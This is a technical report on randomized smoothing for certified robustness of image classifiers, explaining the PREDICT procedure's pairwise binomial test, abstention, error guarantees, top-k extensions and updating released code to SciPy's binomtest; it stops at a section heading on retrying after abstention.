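# Abstention and hypothesis testing in randomized-smoothing prediction

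## What a smoothed classifier is and why its answers must be sampled

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier's answers provably stable under small changes to the input. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. The method adds fresh random noise to each of many copies of one input, runs an existing classifier on each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. A theorem converts the winning margin into a distance, and no change to the input smaller than that distance can make another class win. However, the theorem concerns the true probability of each vote, which nobody can calculate for a modern neural network. Existing procedures therefore count a finite number of votes and run a statistical test on the counts. If the test is inconclusive, they abstain, meaning they return no answer.

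Lecuyer and colleagues first proposed the method, which they called PixelDP. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) then proved the tightest possible version of the theorem for Gaussian noise and wrote the two sampling procedures, PREDICT and CERTIFY, that later work adapts.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen by an attacker to make the classifier give a wrong answer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the typical case for images, in which the change is so slight that a person still sees the original object, but the classifier returns a class the attacker chose. An attacker with full access to the classifier can work out how its output responds to each pixel and nudge every pixel in the direction that moves the output toward a wrong answer. Researchers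 have also altered physical objects, misleading a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers and a face-recognition system with printed eyeglass frames.

Many proposed defences have failed against attacks designed to break them. NIST cites one group that broke thirteen. Testing a defence against known attacks can show only that those attacks fail. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every perturbation up to a stated size, including those no one has thought of. Randomized smoothing is one of three classes of defence that NIST regards as resilient, along with adversarial training (training on manipulated examples) and formal verification. Smoothing reduces accuracy somewhat and certifies only some inputs.

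Perturbation size here means the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. On the usual scale of 0 to 1, a perturbation of norm 1 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by about 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by about 8 steps each.

### The base classifier and the smoothed classifier

The base classifier, f, is the ordinary classifier that smoothing starts from. Write x for the input and ε for the noise. Each coordinate of ε is an independent draw from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The person who sets up the method picks σ, and it stays the same for every input. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class that f is most likely to return on a noisy copy:

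g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest.

Suppose f classifies noisy copies of a photograph as "stop sign" with probability 0.80, "speed limit" with probability 0.15, and other classes with a combined probability of 0.05. Then g returns "stop sign". The leading class has probability p_A = 0.80, and the runner-up has probability p_B = 0.15.

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it guards against. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise at σ = 0.5 has a typical norm of about 194, several hundred times the norm of those perturbations. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes "drown out" the small malicious ones. A base classifier f trained only on clean images often cannot cope with this noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes how such a classifier's predictions fluctuate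 and its certified accuracy drops sharply. The usual remedy is to train f on noisy images, although the theorem makes no assumption about f.

### The certified radius

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues states that g returns the same class at every point closer to x than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹(p), is the point below which a draw falls with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.8) ≈ 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. Φ⁻¹(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1, and Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p).

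Since all the probabilities add up to 1, the runner-up can have at most 1 − p_A. Putting 1 − p_A in place of p_B gives a simpler and more cautious formula:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

For the stop sign at σ = 0.5, the simpler formula gives a radius of 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42, which covers a change of 107 brightness steps in one pixel. The full formula, with p_B = 0.15, gives 0.47. The gap is small because most of the remaining votes went to a single runner-up, which Cohen and colleagues found to be typical. The simpler formula does worse when the votes for other classes are spread over many classes, and it gives no radius unless p_A exceeds one half. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.05, the full formula still gives 0.38.

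The proof runs as follows. An attacker who moves the input from x to x + δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it, and if δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The only known fact about f is how often it returns each class on the old cloud. So the proof looks for the worst case: of all classifiers that return A with probability p_A around x, which one returns A least often around x + δ? The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on how best to tell two distributions apart, identifies it as a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, which loses votes for A as fast as any classifier can when the cloud moves towards that boundary. For this worst case the new probability of A is

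Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the norm of δ. By the same argument a rival can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). As long as the floor under A stays above the ceiling over the rival, g cannot change its answer, and solving for the point where they meet gives R.

In the stop-sign example, a perturbation of norm 0.3 leaves "stop sign" with a probability of at least 0.60 and "speed limit" with at most 0.33. At norm 0.47 both bounds equal 0.46, so the guarantee ends. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses the same kind of bounds and notes that they hold for any architecture and any x.

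Certifying a radius larger than R requires knowing more about f than these probabilities. Cohen and colleagues show that for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier has exactly these probabilities at x, but its smoothed classifier changes its answer under that perturbation. The actual g may keep its answer well beyond R. In one of their examples, g returns the same class everywhere, yet the radius the formula certifies can be arbitrarily small. A small R is therefore weak evidence that g is fragile at x.

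### Why the probabilities have to be estimated

p_A is the probability that f returns class A when Gaussian noise is added to x. For a two-class linear classifier, whose boundary is flat, it has an exact formula: p_A = Φ(distance from x to the boundary, divided by σ). A neural network's class regions have no such simple shape. Computing p_A exactly would require adding up the Gaussian probability over an irregular region in, for the photograph above, 150,528 dimensions. Cohen and colleagues call this the one major drawback of the method, and the difficulty remains after seven years of further work. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which smooths a perceptual hash (a fingerprint that software uses to recognize near-copies of an image), still estimates its probabilities because they "cannot generally be computed exactly".

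Running f on one noisy copy, by contrast, is easy and gives one vote. Estimating the class probabilities by repeating this on many random copies is called Monte Carlo sampling. The share of votes for A in a sample is only an estimate of p_A, and if it is too high, the formula gives a larger radius than the true p_A justifies. If two classes have nearly equal probabilities, the wrong one can even get the most votes in the sample.

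### Votes as coin tosses

For any one class, a vote behaves like the toss of a biased coin. Heads means that f returned this class, and the chance of heads is the class's true probability. The binomial distribution describes the number of heads in n independent tosses. If each toss lands heads with probability p, the chance of exactly k heads is

C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tosses are heads. Twenty tosses of a fair coin give exactly ten heads only about 18% of the time, and fifteen or more about 2% of the time. For the stop sign, 100 votes give 80 on average, with a standard deviation of 4, so a count of 75 or 85 would surprise nobody.

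A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if some default assumption held. Suppose a coin lands heads 15 times out of 20. If the coin is fair, the probability of a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, is 0.041, which is the p-value. For 14 heads it is 0.115. A small p-value is evidence against fairness, but it is not the probability that the coin is fair, which also depends on how common biased coins are. PREDICT uses a p-value of this kind to decide whether one class leads another by more than luck would explain.

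A one-sided lower confidence bound gives the lowest plausible value for the coin's true chance of heads, p. The standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the value of p at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability exactly α, for instance 5%. With k heads in n tosses, it equals the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. For 15 heads in 20 tosses and α = 0.05, the bound is 0.54, compared with an observed share of 0.75. Even 20 heads in 20 tosses give a bound of only 0.86, because a coin with that chance of heads would produce 20 straight heads about once in twenty attempts. Over repeated experiments, the bound exceeds the true probability at most a fraction α of the time.

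*RRISE* (2026) explains that σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is computed with a lower bound on p_A because the estimated share of votes is noisy. At σ = 0.5, 15 votes out of 20 would give a radius of 0.34 if p_A were taken to be 0.75, but the lower bound of 0.54 gives 0.06. With 750 votes out of 1,000, the share is the same, but the bound rises to 0.73 and the radius to 0.30.

The failure probability α is the limit on error that the user sets before looking at any votes. For example, an inspector might toss each coin 20 times and declare it biased when the p-value is at most 0.05, which requires at least 15 heads or at least 15 tails. A fair coin produces such a result 4.1% of the time, slightly less than α = 0.05 because the number of heads can only change in whole steps. With α = 0.001, the inspector needs at least 18 heads or at least 18 tails. Cohen and colleagues used α = 0.001 in most of their experiments.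 The limit applies to each call separately, so a thousand calls at this setting may include up to one false result on average.

### The ideal classifier and the procedures that sample it

Papers often use the same name for the ideal smoothed classifier and for the vote over a finite sample that estimates it. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024), for example, writes g for the majority vote over a finite sample and adds that the algorithm may abstain. In this report, g always means the ideal classifier, which is defined by the true probabilities. It is a fixed function that returns a class at every input, although Cohen and colleagues leave its value undefined where two classes tie exactly for first place. That gap in the definition is not an abstention.

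PREDICT and CERTIFY are procedures a computer can run. Both draw random noise, so two calls on the same input may return different results, and both can abstain.

| | Smoothed classifier g | PREDICT | CERTIFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | An ideal function | A sampling procedure | A sampling procedure |
| Possible results | A class | A class, or abstention | A class with a radius, or abstention |
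| What α limits | Nothing: g involves no sampling | The chance of returning a class other than g(x) | The chance of returning a class and radius when g does not keep that class throughout the radius |

PREDICT compares the vote counts of the two leading classes. CERTIFY picks a candidate class from a small batch of votes, then uses a large fresh batch to bound that class's probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues made a prediction from 100 votes in 0.15 seconds, but took 110 seconds to certify one image with 100,000 votes.

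A "false" answer in this sense is one that disagrees with g, even if g is wrong about the photograph. If g classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, PREDICT should return "speed limit".

The parameter α limits how often PREDICT returns a wrong answer, but it does not limit how often PREDICT abstains. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, PREDICT either abstains or returns g(x). *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) instead describes the procedure as abstaining with probability at most α and otherwise returning the smoothed classifier's answer. The coin inspector with 20 tosses and α = 0.05 reaches no verdict on about 96% of fair coins, and lowering α to 0.001 makes verdicts rarer for both fair and biased coins.

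## Returning a class or abstaining: the test on the two leading counts

PREDICT takes the base classifier f, the noise level σ, the input x, the number of votes n and the failure probability α, and runs in five steps.

1. Draw n independent samples of Gaussian noise, add each one to x, and run f on the n noisy copies.
2. Count the votes for each class.
3. Take the two largest counts, n_A for the leading class and n_B for the runner-up.
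4. Compute the two-sided p-value of n_A heads in n_A + n_B tosses of a fair coin.
5. If the p-value is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

For the stop sign, 100 votes might split into 80 for "stop sign", 15 for "speed limit" and 5 for other classes. PREDICT sets the 5 aside and tests whether 80 heads in 95 tosses is consistent with a fair coin. The p-value is below one in ten billion, so it returns "stop sign". A less clear photograph might give 55 votes to "stop sign" and 40 to "speed limit", for a p-value of 0.15, and PREDICT abstains at any usual α. If two classes tie for the most votes, the p-value is 1 and PREDICT always abstains.

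### Why the other votes drop out

The test does not use the five votes for other classes. If A and B each have probability p, a vote for either of them is for A with probability p/(p + p) = 1/2, whatever p is. So when the two classes are equally likely, n_A behaves like the number of heads in n_A + n_B tosses of a fair coin. On ImageNet, PREDICT can therefore run the test without any information about the other 998 of the 1,000 classes.

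The test comes from *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, in which Hung and Fithian (2016) study when the winner of a noisy comparison is really the best. Their example is a February 2016 poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, in which they count 276 votes for Donald Trump, 214 for Ted Cruz and 400 for other candidates or "Don't know". If Trump and Cruz had equal support, the number of Trump votes among their combined 490 would be distributed like the number of heads in 490 fair coin flips. The two-sided p-value is 0.006, so Trump's lead is statistically significant at α = 0.05. At α = 0.001, PREDICT would abstain on the same counts, because Trump would have needed at least 282 of the 490 votes.

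The leading class only needs to be tested against the runner-up. Hung and Fithian prove that this comparison gives the largest p-value of any between the leader and a single rival, so a leader that passes it would pass the others too.

The other classes do affect the result indirectly, because each vote they take leaves one fewer for the comparison between A and B.

### How many votes the leader needs

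Suppose all 100 votes fall on two classes and α = 0.001. A fair coin gives 67 or more heads in 100 tosses with probability 0.00044. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.0009, so PREDICT returns the leader at 67 to 33. At 66 to 34 the p-value is 0.0018 and PREDICT abstains. With 1,000 votes the leader needs at least 553, since the p-value is 0.0009 at 553 and 0.0011 at 552.

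The same calculation at other settings gives the smallest count at which PREDICT returns the leader, when all the votes fall on two classes:

| α | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 61 | 532 | 5,099 |
| 0.01 | 64 | 542 | 5,130 |
| 0.001 | 67 | 553 | 5,166 |

To a good approximation, the test at α = 0.001 returns a class when the lead, n_A − n_B, is at least 3.29 times the square root of n_A + n_B. A standard normal draw exceeds 3.29 in absolute value with probability 0.001. When the two counts total 100, the approximation requires a lead of 33, and the exact test requires 34.

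The leader needs a smaller lead when other classes take some of the votes. If 50 of the 100 votes scatter over minor classes, PREDICT returns the leader at 37 to 13, a lead of 24, although the leader has only 37% of all the votes. Hung and Fithian compare this with the best earlier method, a 1967 rule by Gupta and Nagel that fixes the required lead in advance from the number of votes and the number of classes. Such a rule must cover the worst case, in which all the votes fall on two classes, so with 100 votes at α = 0.001 it would require a lead of about 31 even if half the votes went to other classes.

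The difference grows with the number of classes. In one of Hung and Fithian's comparisons, 50 people vote among ten candidates, one of whom has 30% support while the other nine share the rest equally. At α = 0.05, their test detects the true leader about 30% of the time, compared with about 10% for the older rule. With two candidates, the two methods are the same.

### Choosing n and α

Each vote is one run of f, so prediction time grows with the number of votes. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per ImageNet prediction at n = 10,000, a hundred times as long as at n = 100. More votes let PREDICT detect narrower leads, as measured by the leader's true share of the votes that go to the top two classes. If that share is 60%, about 270 votes for those two classes give PREDICT an even chance of returning the leader at α = 0.001. At 51% it takes about 27,000, and at 50.1% about 2.7 million.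 Halving the lead quadruples the number of votes needed, so no fixed n removes abstention altogether.

PREDICT can return a class only if the number of votes n is large enough that 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, the p-value of a unanimous vote, is no larger than α. At α = 0.001 this requires at least 11 votes, which give a p-value of 0.00098 when unanimous. With 10 votes the smallest possible p-value is 0.002, so PREDICT would abstain on every input.

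A smaller α means more abstentions, but the effect is modest when n is large. At n = 1,000, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the requirement from 532 votes to 553, and lowering it further to one in a million raises the requirement only to 578. At n = 100, going from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the requirement by six votes out of 100, which matters more. Increasing n will usually reduce abstentions more than loosening α.

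It is best to fix the number of votes and α before looking at the counts. If an operator draws 100 votes, sees an abstention, then draws another 100 and tests again, each attempt adds another chance of error, so α no longer limits the total chance of error. To keep that total at or below 0.001 over two attempts, the operator could run each at α = 0.0005.

### Two-sided or one-sided

A one-sided test might seem sufficient because only one class can lead. It would not double the tail probability, so it would be slightly easier to pass than the two-sided test. At α = 0.001, it requires 66 votes out of 100 instead of 67, and 550 out of 1,000 instead of 553.

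PREDICT chooses the leader after seeing the votes, which makes a one-sided test too lenient. If two classes are equally likely, the test lets PREDICT return a class whenever either gets at least 66 votes. That happens 0.18% of the time, almost twice the intended limit. The two-sided test corrects for this by counting both directions. Hung and Fithian note that no further correction is needed, however many classes there are, which they call surprising.

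PREDICT's guarantee limits the chance of returning the wrong class, and when two classes are nearly tied, the wrong one leads only about half the time. Hung and Fithian show that with K classes the test can therefore run at α × K/(K − 1) and still keep its overall error below α. For two classes this doubles α, which restores the one-sided threshold of 66 votes. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet it raises α by 0.1%, which makes no practical difference. Cohen and colleagues use α without this adjustment.

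### The alternative: more than half of all votes

A different rule uses only the leading class's count out of all n votes. It computes a one-sided lower confidence bound on that class's probability and returns the class if the bound exceeds 1/2, since a class with more than half the probability must be the most likely one. CERTIFY uses this rule because its radius formula, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), is positive only when p_A exceeds 1/2.

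For returning a class without a radius, the one-half rule is often much stricter than it needs to be. If f returns class A with probability 0.45, B with 0.30 and C with 0.25 on some input, the smoothed classifier's answer is A. In practice the one-half rule never returns a class for this input, because the true p_A is below 1/2 and more votes only bring the lower bound closer to 0.45. The bound could still exceed 1/2 by chance, but at n = 100 class A would need 66 votes when 45 are expected, which happens about once in 50,000 calls. At n = 1,000 the chance is below one in a billion.

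With the pairwise test, PREDICT returns A in about 99% of calls at n = 1,000. The average counts are then 450 for A and 300 for B, which give a p-value of about 0.00000005. The average counts first pass the test at about n = 375, and with 100 votes PREDICT usually abstains here too.

The table applies both rules to some possible results of 100 votes, with α = 0.001.

| Leader | Runner-up | All others | p-value of the pairwise test | Pairwise test | One-half rule |
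|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 33 | 0 | 0.0009 | Returns leader | Returns leader |
| 66 | 34 | 0 | 0.0018 | Abstains | Returns leader |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.000009 | Returns leader | Abstains |
| 45 | 30 | 25 | 0.105 | Abstains | Abstains |
| 37 | 13 | 50 | 0.0009 | Returns leader | Abstains |

The second row is nearly the only case where the one-half rule does better. With 100 votes, there are only two splits, 66 to 34 and 66 to 33, at which it returns a class and the pairwise test abstains. The one-half rule has this small advantage because it is one-sided.

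PREDICT can therefore return a class on inputs where CERTIFY will abstain however many votes it draws. The prediction on these inputs can still be robust. With true probabilities of 0.45 and 0.30 for the top two classes, the full formula for the radius gives 0.20σ, so g returns the same class within that distance of x.

The two leading counts also give a lower bound on the size of the lead, measured as the ratio p_A/p_B. From the Iowa poll, Hung and Fithian conclude at the 95% level that Trump had at least 7.5% more support than Cruz, and a sharper version of the calculation raises this to 10.8%. This bound cannot replace the lower bound on p_A in the radius formula, because a ratio of 1.5 could come from probabilities of 0.45 and 0.30 or of 0.06 and 0.04.

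### Returning the k likeliest classes

Some applications, such as web search and recommendation, show a user several likely labels. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to these applications. Its smoothed classifier returns the set of the k classes with the largest probabilities under the noise, and is the ordinary g when k = 1.

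Jia and colleagues' version of PREDICT takes the k + 1 largest counts and applies the pairwise test to each neighbouring pair in the ranking, from first against second down to place k against place k + 1. Each test uses the full α. The procedure abstains at the first failure, and if every test passes, it returns the set of the top k classes. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the procedure either abstains or returns the right set.

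Hung and Fithian had already justified testing down a ranking in this way without dividing α among the tests. In the Iowa poll, at α = 0.05, the first four places pass, and the fifth fails because Rand Paul and Jeb Bush have 36 votes each. Hung and Fithian's procedure keeps the ranks confirmed before the failure and reports the top four in order. By contrast, Jia and colleagues' procedure returns nothing if any of its k tests fails.

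The procedure tests the order of the classes within the set, even though that order doesn't matter. Suppose that k = 2 and that 1,000 votes split into 480 for A, 470 for B and 50 for C. A and B are clearly the two most likely classes, but the first comparison, 480 against 470, has a p-value of 0.77, so the procedure abstains.

Asking for more classes never reduces abstention. The first of the k comparisons is the same test that ordinary PREDICT performs, so on any given set of votes the top-k version abstains whenever PREDICT does, and sometimes when PREDICT does not. For example, with class probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, ordinary PREDICT needs about 375 votes for the expected counts to pass its test. The top-2 version must also separate 0.30 from 0.25, which takes about 2,400 votes.

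The certified radius behaves in the opposite way. For a chosen label l, Jia and colleagues certify a distance R within which l stays among the top k, wherever it ranks inside the set. R is the solution of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_l) − R/σ) = min over t = 1, …, k of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_S(t)) + R/σ)/t.

Here p_l is the probability of label l, and p_S(t) is the sum of the t smallest among the k largest probabilities of other classes. In practice a lower bound replaces p_l and upper bounds replace the others. The left side is the lowest probability l can have after a perturbation of norm R. The right side is an upper bound on the kth largest probability among the other classes after the same perturbation. Label l leaves the top k only if k other classes all become more probable than it, and the least probable of any t classes has at most their combined probability divided by t. For k = 1 the equation reduces to the radius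 formula of Cohen and colleagues.

For the input with probabilities 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, class A stays in first place up to a distance of 0.20σ and in the top two up to 0.305σ. At 0.305σ, B and C could each reach one third and draw level with A. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, Jia and colleagues certified that the correct label stays in the top k at radius 0.5 for 46.6% of images when k = 1, 57.8% when k = 3 and 62.8% when k = 5.

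### Running the released code

Cohen and colleagues released code that implements both procedures in a Python class called `Smooth`. Its `predict` function takes the input, n, α and a batch size, and returns a class number, or −1 if it abstains. Many later projects have copied the file. Microsoft's *core.py* is a complete copy and follows the five steps closely. It adds noise to the input in batches, counts the predicted classes, sorts the counts, and tests the top two.

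Using −1 to mark an abstention can cause silent errors. In Python, index −1 refers to the last item of a list, so a program that looks up a class name without first checking for abstention will print the name of the last class. Averaging or tallying the outputs without this check can also give wrong results.

The descriptions of α are also imprecise. The README of the released code, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, describes `alpha` as "the confidence level", but the function takes the failure probability. A user who took this literally and entered 0.999 would get the leading class almost every time, with hardly any protection against a wrong one. The comment in Microsoft's copy gives the probability that the returned class equals g(x) as at least 1 − α, without mentioning abstention. An example in a README on GitHub uses sensible values, with 1,000 votes per image and an `alpha` of 0.001, on every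 hundredth image of the ImageNet test set.

A more immediate problem is that the original file no longer loads on a current Python installation. It calculates the p-value with `binom_test`, a function from the numerical library SciPy, which deprecated it in version 1.10.0 and removed it in version 1.12.0 in favour of `binomtest`. Copies on GitHub, including Microsoft's and one that defines a modified class called `SemanticSmooth`, also import `binom_test` in their opening lines. With SciPy 1.12.0 or later, that import stops the whole file from loading, so even `certify`, which never calls the function, is unavailable.

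The replacement is not a simple change of name. The old function returned the p-value as a plain number. SciPy's *binomtest*, available since version 1.7.0, returns an object that holds the p-value along with the observed proportion. Weckesser (2020), in *Replacing binom_test with binomtest in stats*, explained the change as part of an effort to let SciPy's tests return more information and offer confidence intervals. The line in `predict` that decides whether to abstain therefore becomes:

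`if binomtest(count1, count1 + count2, p=0.5).pvalue > alpha:`

Without `.pvalue`, comparing the object itself with a number would raise an error in Python. By default, the new function runs the two-sided test that PREDICT requires. It accepts arrays of counts, so one call can test a whole batch of images.

The object that `binomtest` returns can also supply the lower confidence bound for the one-half rule. For a one-sided bound, the user must set `alternative='greater'` in the call to `binomtest` and then call `proportion_ci(confidence_level=1 - alpha)` on the result, which uses the exact method by default. The older code gets the same bound from statsmodels, whose function returns a two-sided interval, so it passes in twice the desired α and keeps only the lower end. Someone who replaces that call but leaves the SciPy test at its two-sided default will get a slightly low bound, and the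 procedure will abstain somewhat more often than it should.

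## What the error guarantee covers when the top two classes are close

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any base classifier, input and number of votes, a single call to PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α over the random noise in that call. This bound holds however close the top two classes are. It does not limit how often PREDICT abstains, so a procedure that always abstained would also satisfy it. When the top two classes are nearly tied, PREDICT almost always abstains.

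### Why the number of classes does not matter

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 999 could be returned by mistake. If each had a separate chance α of this, the total chance of error could reach 999α. The usual remedy is to run each test at α/999. *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* (2025) credits a 1987 paper by Gutmann and Maymin with first avoiding such a correction when checking that a winner is the best. Their result covered independent measurements with equal spread. Hung and Fithian extended it to vote counts, which are not independent because a vote for one class is a vote the others don't get.

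Call the truly most likely class A. The argument has four steps.

1. PREDICT can return a wrong class j only if j leads the votes. The chance of returning j is therefore the chance that j leads, multiplied by the chance that j passes the test given that it leads.
2. Only one class leads in any sample, if a random draw settles ties. So if the second factor is at most α for every wrong class, the total error is at most α times the chance that some wrong class leads. That chance is at most 1, however many classes there are.
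3. To bound the second factor, compare j with A. Suppose they share 100 votes and are equally likely. Then j gets 67 or more with probability 0.00044. It leads A in half of all samples, and those with 67 or more votes are all in that half. Given that j leads, the probability is therefore twice as large, 0.00087, which is the two-sided p-value of a 67 to 33 split. If A is more likely than j, such a split is rarer still.
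4. PREDICT does not know which class is A, so it tests the leader against the runner-up. That comparison gives the largest p-value, so a leader that passes it would also pass against A. The p-value measures how easily a fair coin reaches the leader's count, and a smaller rival means fewer tosses in which to reach it.

Step 3 is harder when a third class has more votes than A, because j must then beat that class to lead. Hung and Fithian handle this case with a property called Schur concavity. For vote counts, it means that an even split is more probable than a lopsided one when all classes are equally likely.

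The fourth step also relies on every count coming from the same kind of vote. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (2025) finds that when measurements have different amounts of noise, the runner-up does not always give the largest p-value. Suppose the winner measures 10 and the runner-up 7, each with variance 1, and a third candidate measures 6 with variance 9. The winner is 2.1 standard errors ahead of the runner-up but only 1.3 ahead of the third candidate, so the third is harder to rule out. The same problem could arise if PREDICT averaged f's confidence scores instead of counting votes, since the scores for different classes can vary by different amounts.

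### The word "exactly" in the proof

Cohen and colleagues prove their proposition by writing the error probability as the chance that a wrong class leads times the chance that PREDICT does not abstain given that a wrong class leads. They drop the first factor, which is at most 1, and cite Hung and Fithian for the claim that the second is "exactly α".

The conditional probability should be given as "at most α". First, vote counts change in whole steps, and Hung and Fithian reach exactly α by assuming a test that makes a random choice when the count falls on the threshold. With 100 votes on two classes and α = 0.001, such a test would always return a leader with 67 votes and would return a leader with 66 votes about one time in seven. PREDICT never returns a leader with 66, so when the two classes are nearly tied, the conditional probability is 0.00087. With only 10 votes it is zero. Second,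 the probability falls when A has a lead. With class probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and 1,000 votes, it is about 0.00015. The proposition still holds, because its proof needs only an upper bound.

Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, found a gap in how the cited theorem handles tied counts. For example, suppose that of six votes, class C has two, and classes A and B, which are equally likely, share the other four. B gets all four with probability 1/16. The theorem's proof treats B as the winner half the time, so the probability that B got all four votes, given that it won, is 1/8. But a 2–2 split is a three-way tie with C, and a random draw picks B one time in three. B therefore wins with probability 7/16, and the conditional probability rises to 1/7.

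This affects the comparison between B and one particular rival. In the same example, PREDICT would compare B's four votes with C's two, get a p-value of 0.69, and abstain. It also abstains whenever the two leading counts are equal. The overall bound has some slack too, since with K classes, A leads in at least 1/K of samples, and those samples contribute no error. Three-way ties for first place are uncommon among hundreds of votes, so the gap matters more in theory than in practice.

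### What happens as the lead shrinks

The table shows how PREDICT behaves with 1,000 votes and α = 0.001 when all the votes fall on two classes. PREDICT abstains unless the leading class gets at least 553 votes. The percentages come from the normal approximation to the binomial distribution.

| p_A | p_B | Returns A | Returns B (wrong) | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 99.9% | practically never | practically none |
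| 0.55 | 0.45 | 44% | practically never | practically none |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 2.0% | 0.0002% | 0.01% |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36% | 0.004% | 1% |
| 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.13% | 0.014% | 9% |
| 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.056% | 0.036% | 39% |
| just above 0.5 | just below 0.5 | 0.045% | 0.045% | 50% |

As the lead shrinks, the chance that PREDICT answers falls towards 0.09%, so it eventually abstains on more than 99.9% of calls. The chance of a wrong answer rises but never exceeds 0.045%, which is less than half of α. With two classes, this chance stays below α/2 because the wrong class leads at most half the time. With many nearly tied classes, a wrong one leads more often, so the bound is closer to α.

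With enough votes, PREDICT rarely abstains for any fixed nonzero lead, however small. For example, if class A has probability 0.51 and the runner-up has 0.49, A's expected count from 1,000 votes is 510, with a standard deviation of 15.8. The required count is 553, which is 2.7 standard deviations above the expected count, so PREDICT returns a class in about 0.4% of calls. With 10,000 votes, the expected count is 5,100 and the required count is 5,166, which is 1.3 standard deviations above it, and PREDICT returns a class in about 10% of calls. With 100,000 votes, the expected count is 51,000 and the required count is only about 50,520, which is three standard deviations below it, and PREDICT returns a class in 99.9% of calls.

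### How many votes a given lead needs

In n votes, A is expected to lead B by n(p_A − p_B), and the two classes together are expected to get n(p_A + p_B) votes. PREDICT returns a class when the lead is at least z times the square root of the combined count, where z is 3.29 for α = 0.001. Setting the expected lead equal to this threshold gives

n(p_A − p_B) = z√(n(p_A + p_B)),

and solving for n gives

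n = z²(p_A + p_B)/(p_A − p_B)².

At this n, PREDICT has about an even chance of answering. Replacing z with z + 1.64 gives the n for a 95% chance, and z + 3.09 gives the n for 99.9%. When the top two classes have probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, PREDICT needs 27,000 votes for an even chance, 61,000 for 95% and 102,000 for 99.9%.

The number of votes needed to detect a gap rises steeply as the top two classes approach a tie, because the gap is in the denominator, but it falls when the two classes hold a smaller share of the votes, which lowers the numerator. Probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04 differ by 0.02, just as 0.51 and 0.49 do, but they need only 2,700 votes for an even chance of detecting the gap, because the difference between two small counts fluctuates less.

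The failure probability α affects the number of votes needed through z², which is 3.8 at α = 0.05, 10.8 at α = 0.001 and 23.9 at α = one in a million. Lowering α from 0.001 to one in a million therefore requires a little over twice as many votes.

### Wrong answers among the answers given

The guarantee covers all calls to PREDICT, including those that end in abstention, so it does not limit the share of wrong answers among the calls that return a class. Cohen and colleagues bound the chance that PREDICT answers if the wrong class leads in the sample, but a user who has received an answer wants to know the chance that the wrong class led when PREDICT answered.

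When PREDICT returns a class that led by L votes, the odds that it is right can be calculated exactly. Suppose A and B are the only two classes in contention, and A is the more probable. Swapping the A and B votes turns any set of votes in which A leads by L into one in which B leads by L. The first set is more probable than the second by a factor of (p_A/p_B)^L, so the odds are (p_A/p_B)^L to 1 that the returned class is A. With class probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and 1,000 votes, L is at least 106 and the odds are at least 69 to 1. With 100 votes, L can be as small as 34, which gives odds of only 3.9 to 1. About one answer in five is then wrong, although PREDICT answers only about once in 900 calls.

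When p_A/p_B is very close to 1, the odds that the class with more votes is the true top class are close to even, whatever the lead. A user cannot detect this from the votes, because the odds depend on the unknown true probabilities. A count of 67 to 33 looks the same whether the leading class has a true probability of 0.67 or the two classes are nearly tied and one got ahead by chance.

Whether this matters depends on how many inputs are near-ties. Suppose 1% of inputs are almost exact ties and the rest are clear cases that PREDICT always answers. At n = 1,000, about nine in a million inputs would be near-ties that get an answer, and about half of those answers would be wrong. These errors are a tiny share of all answers, but an operator who looked only at near-ties would see a much higher error rate.

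### Retrying after an abstention

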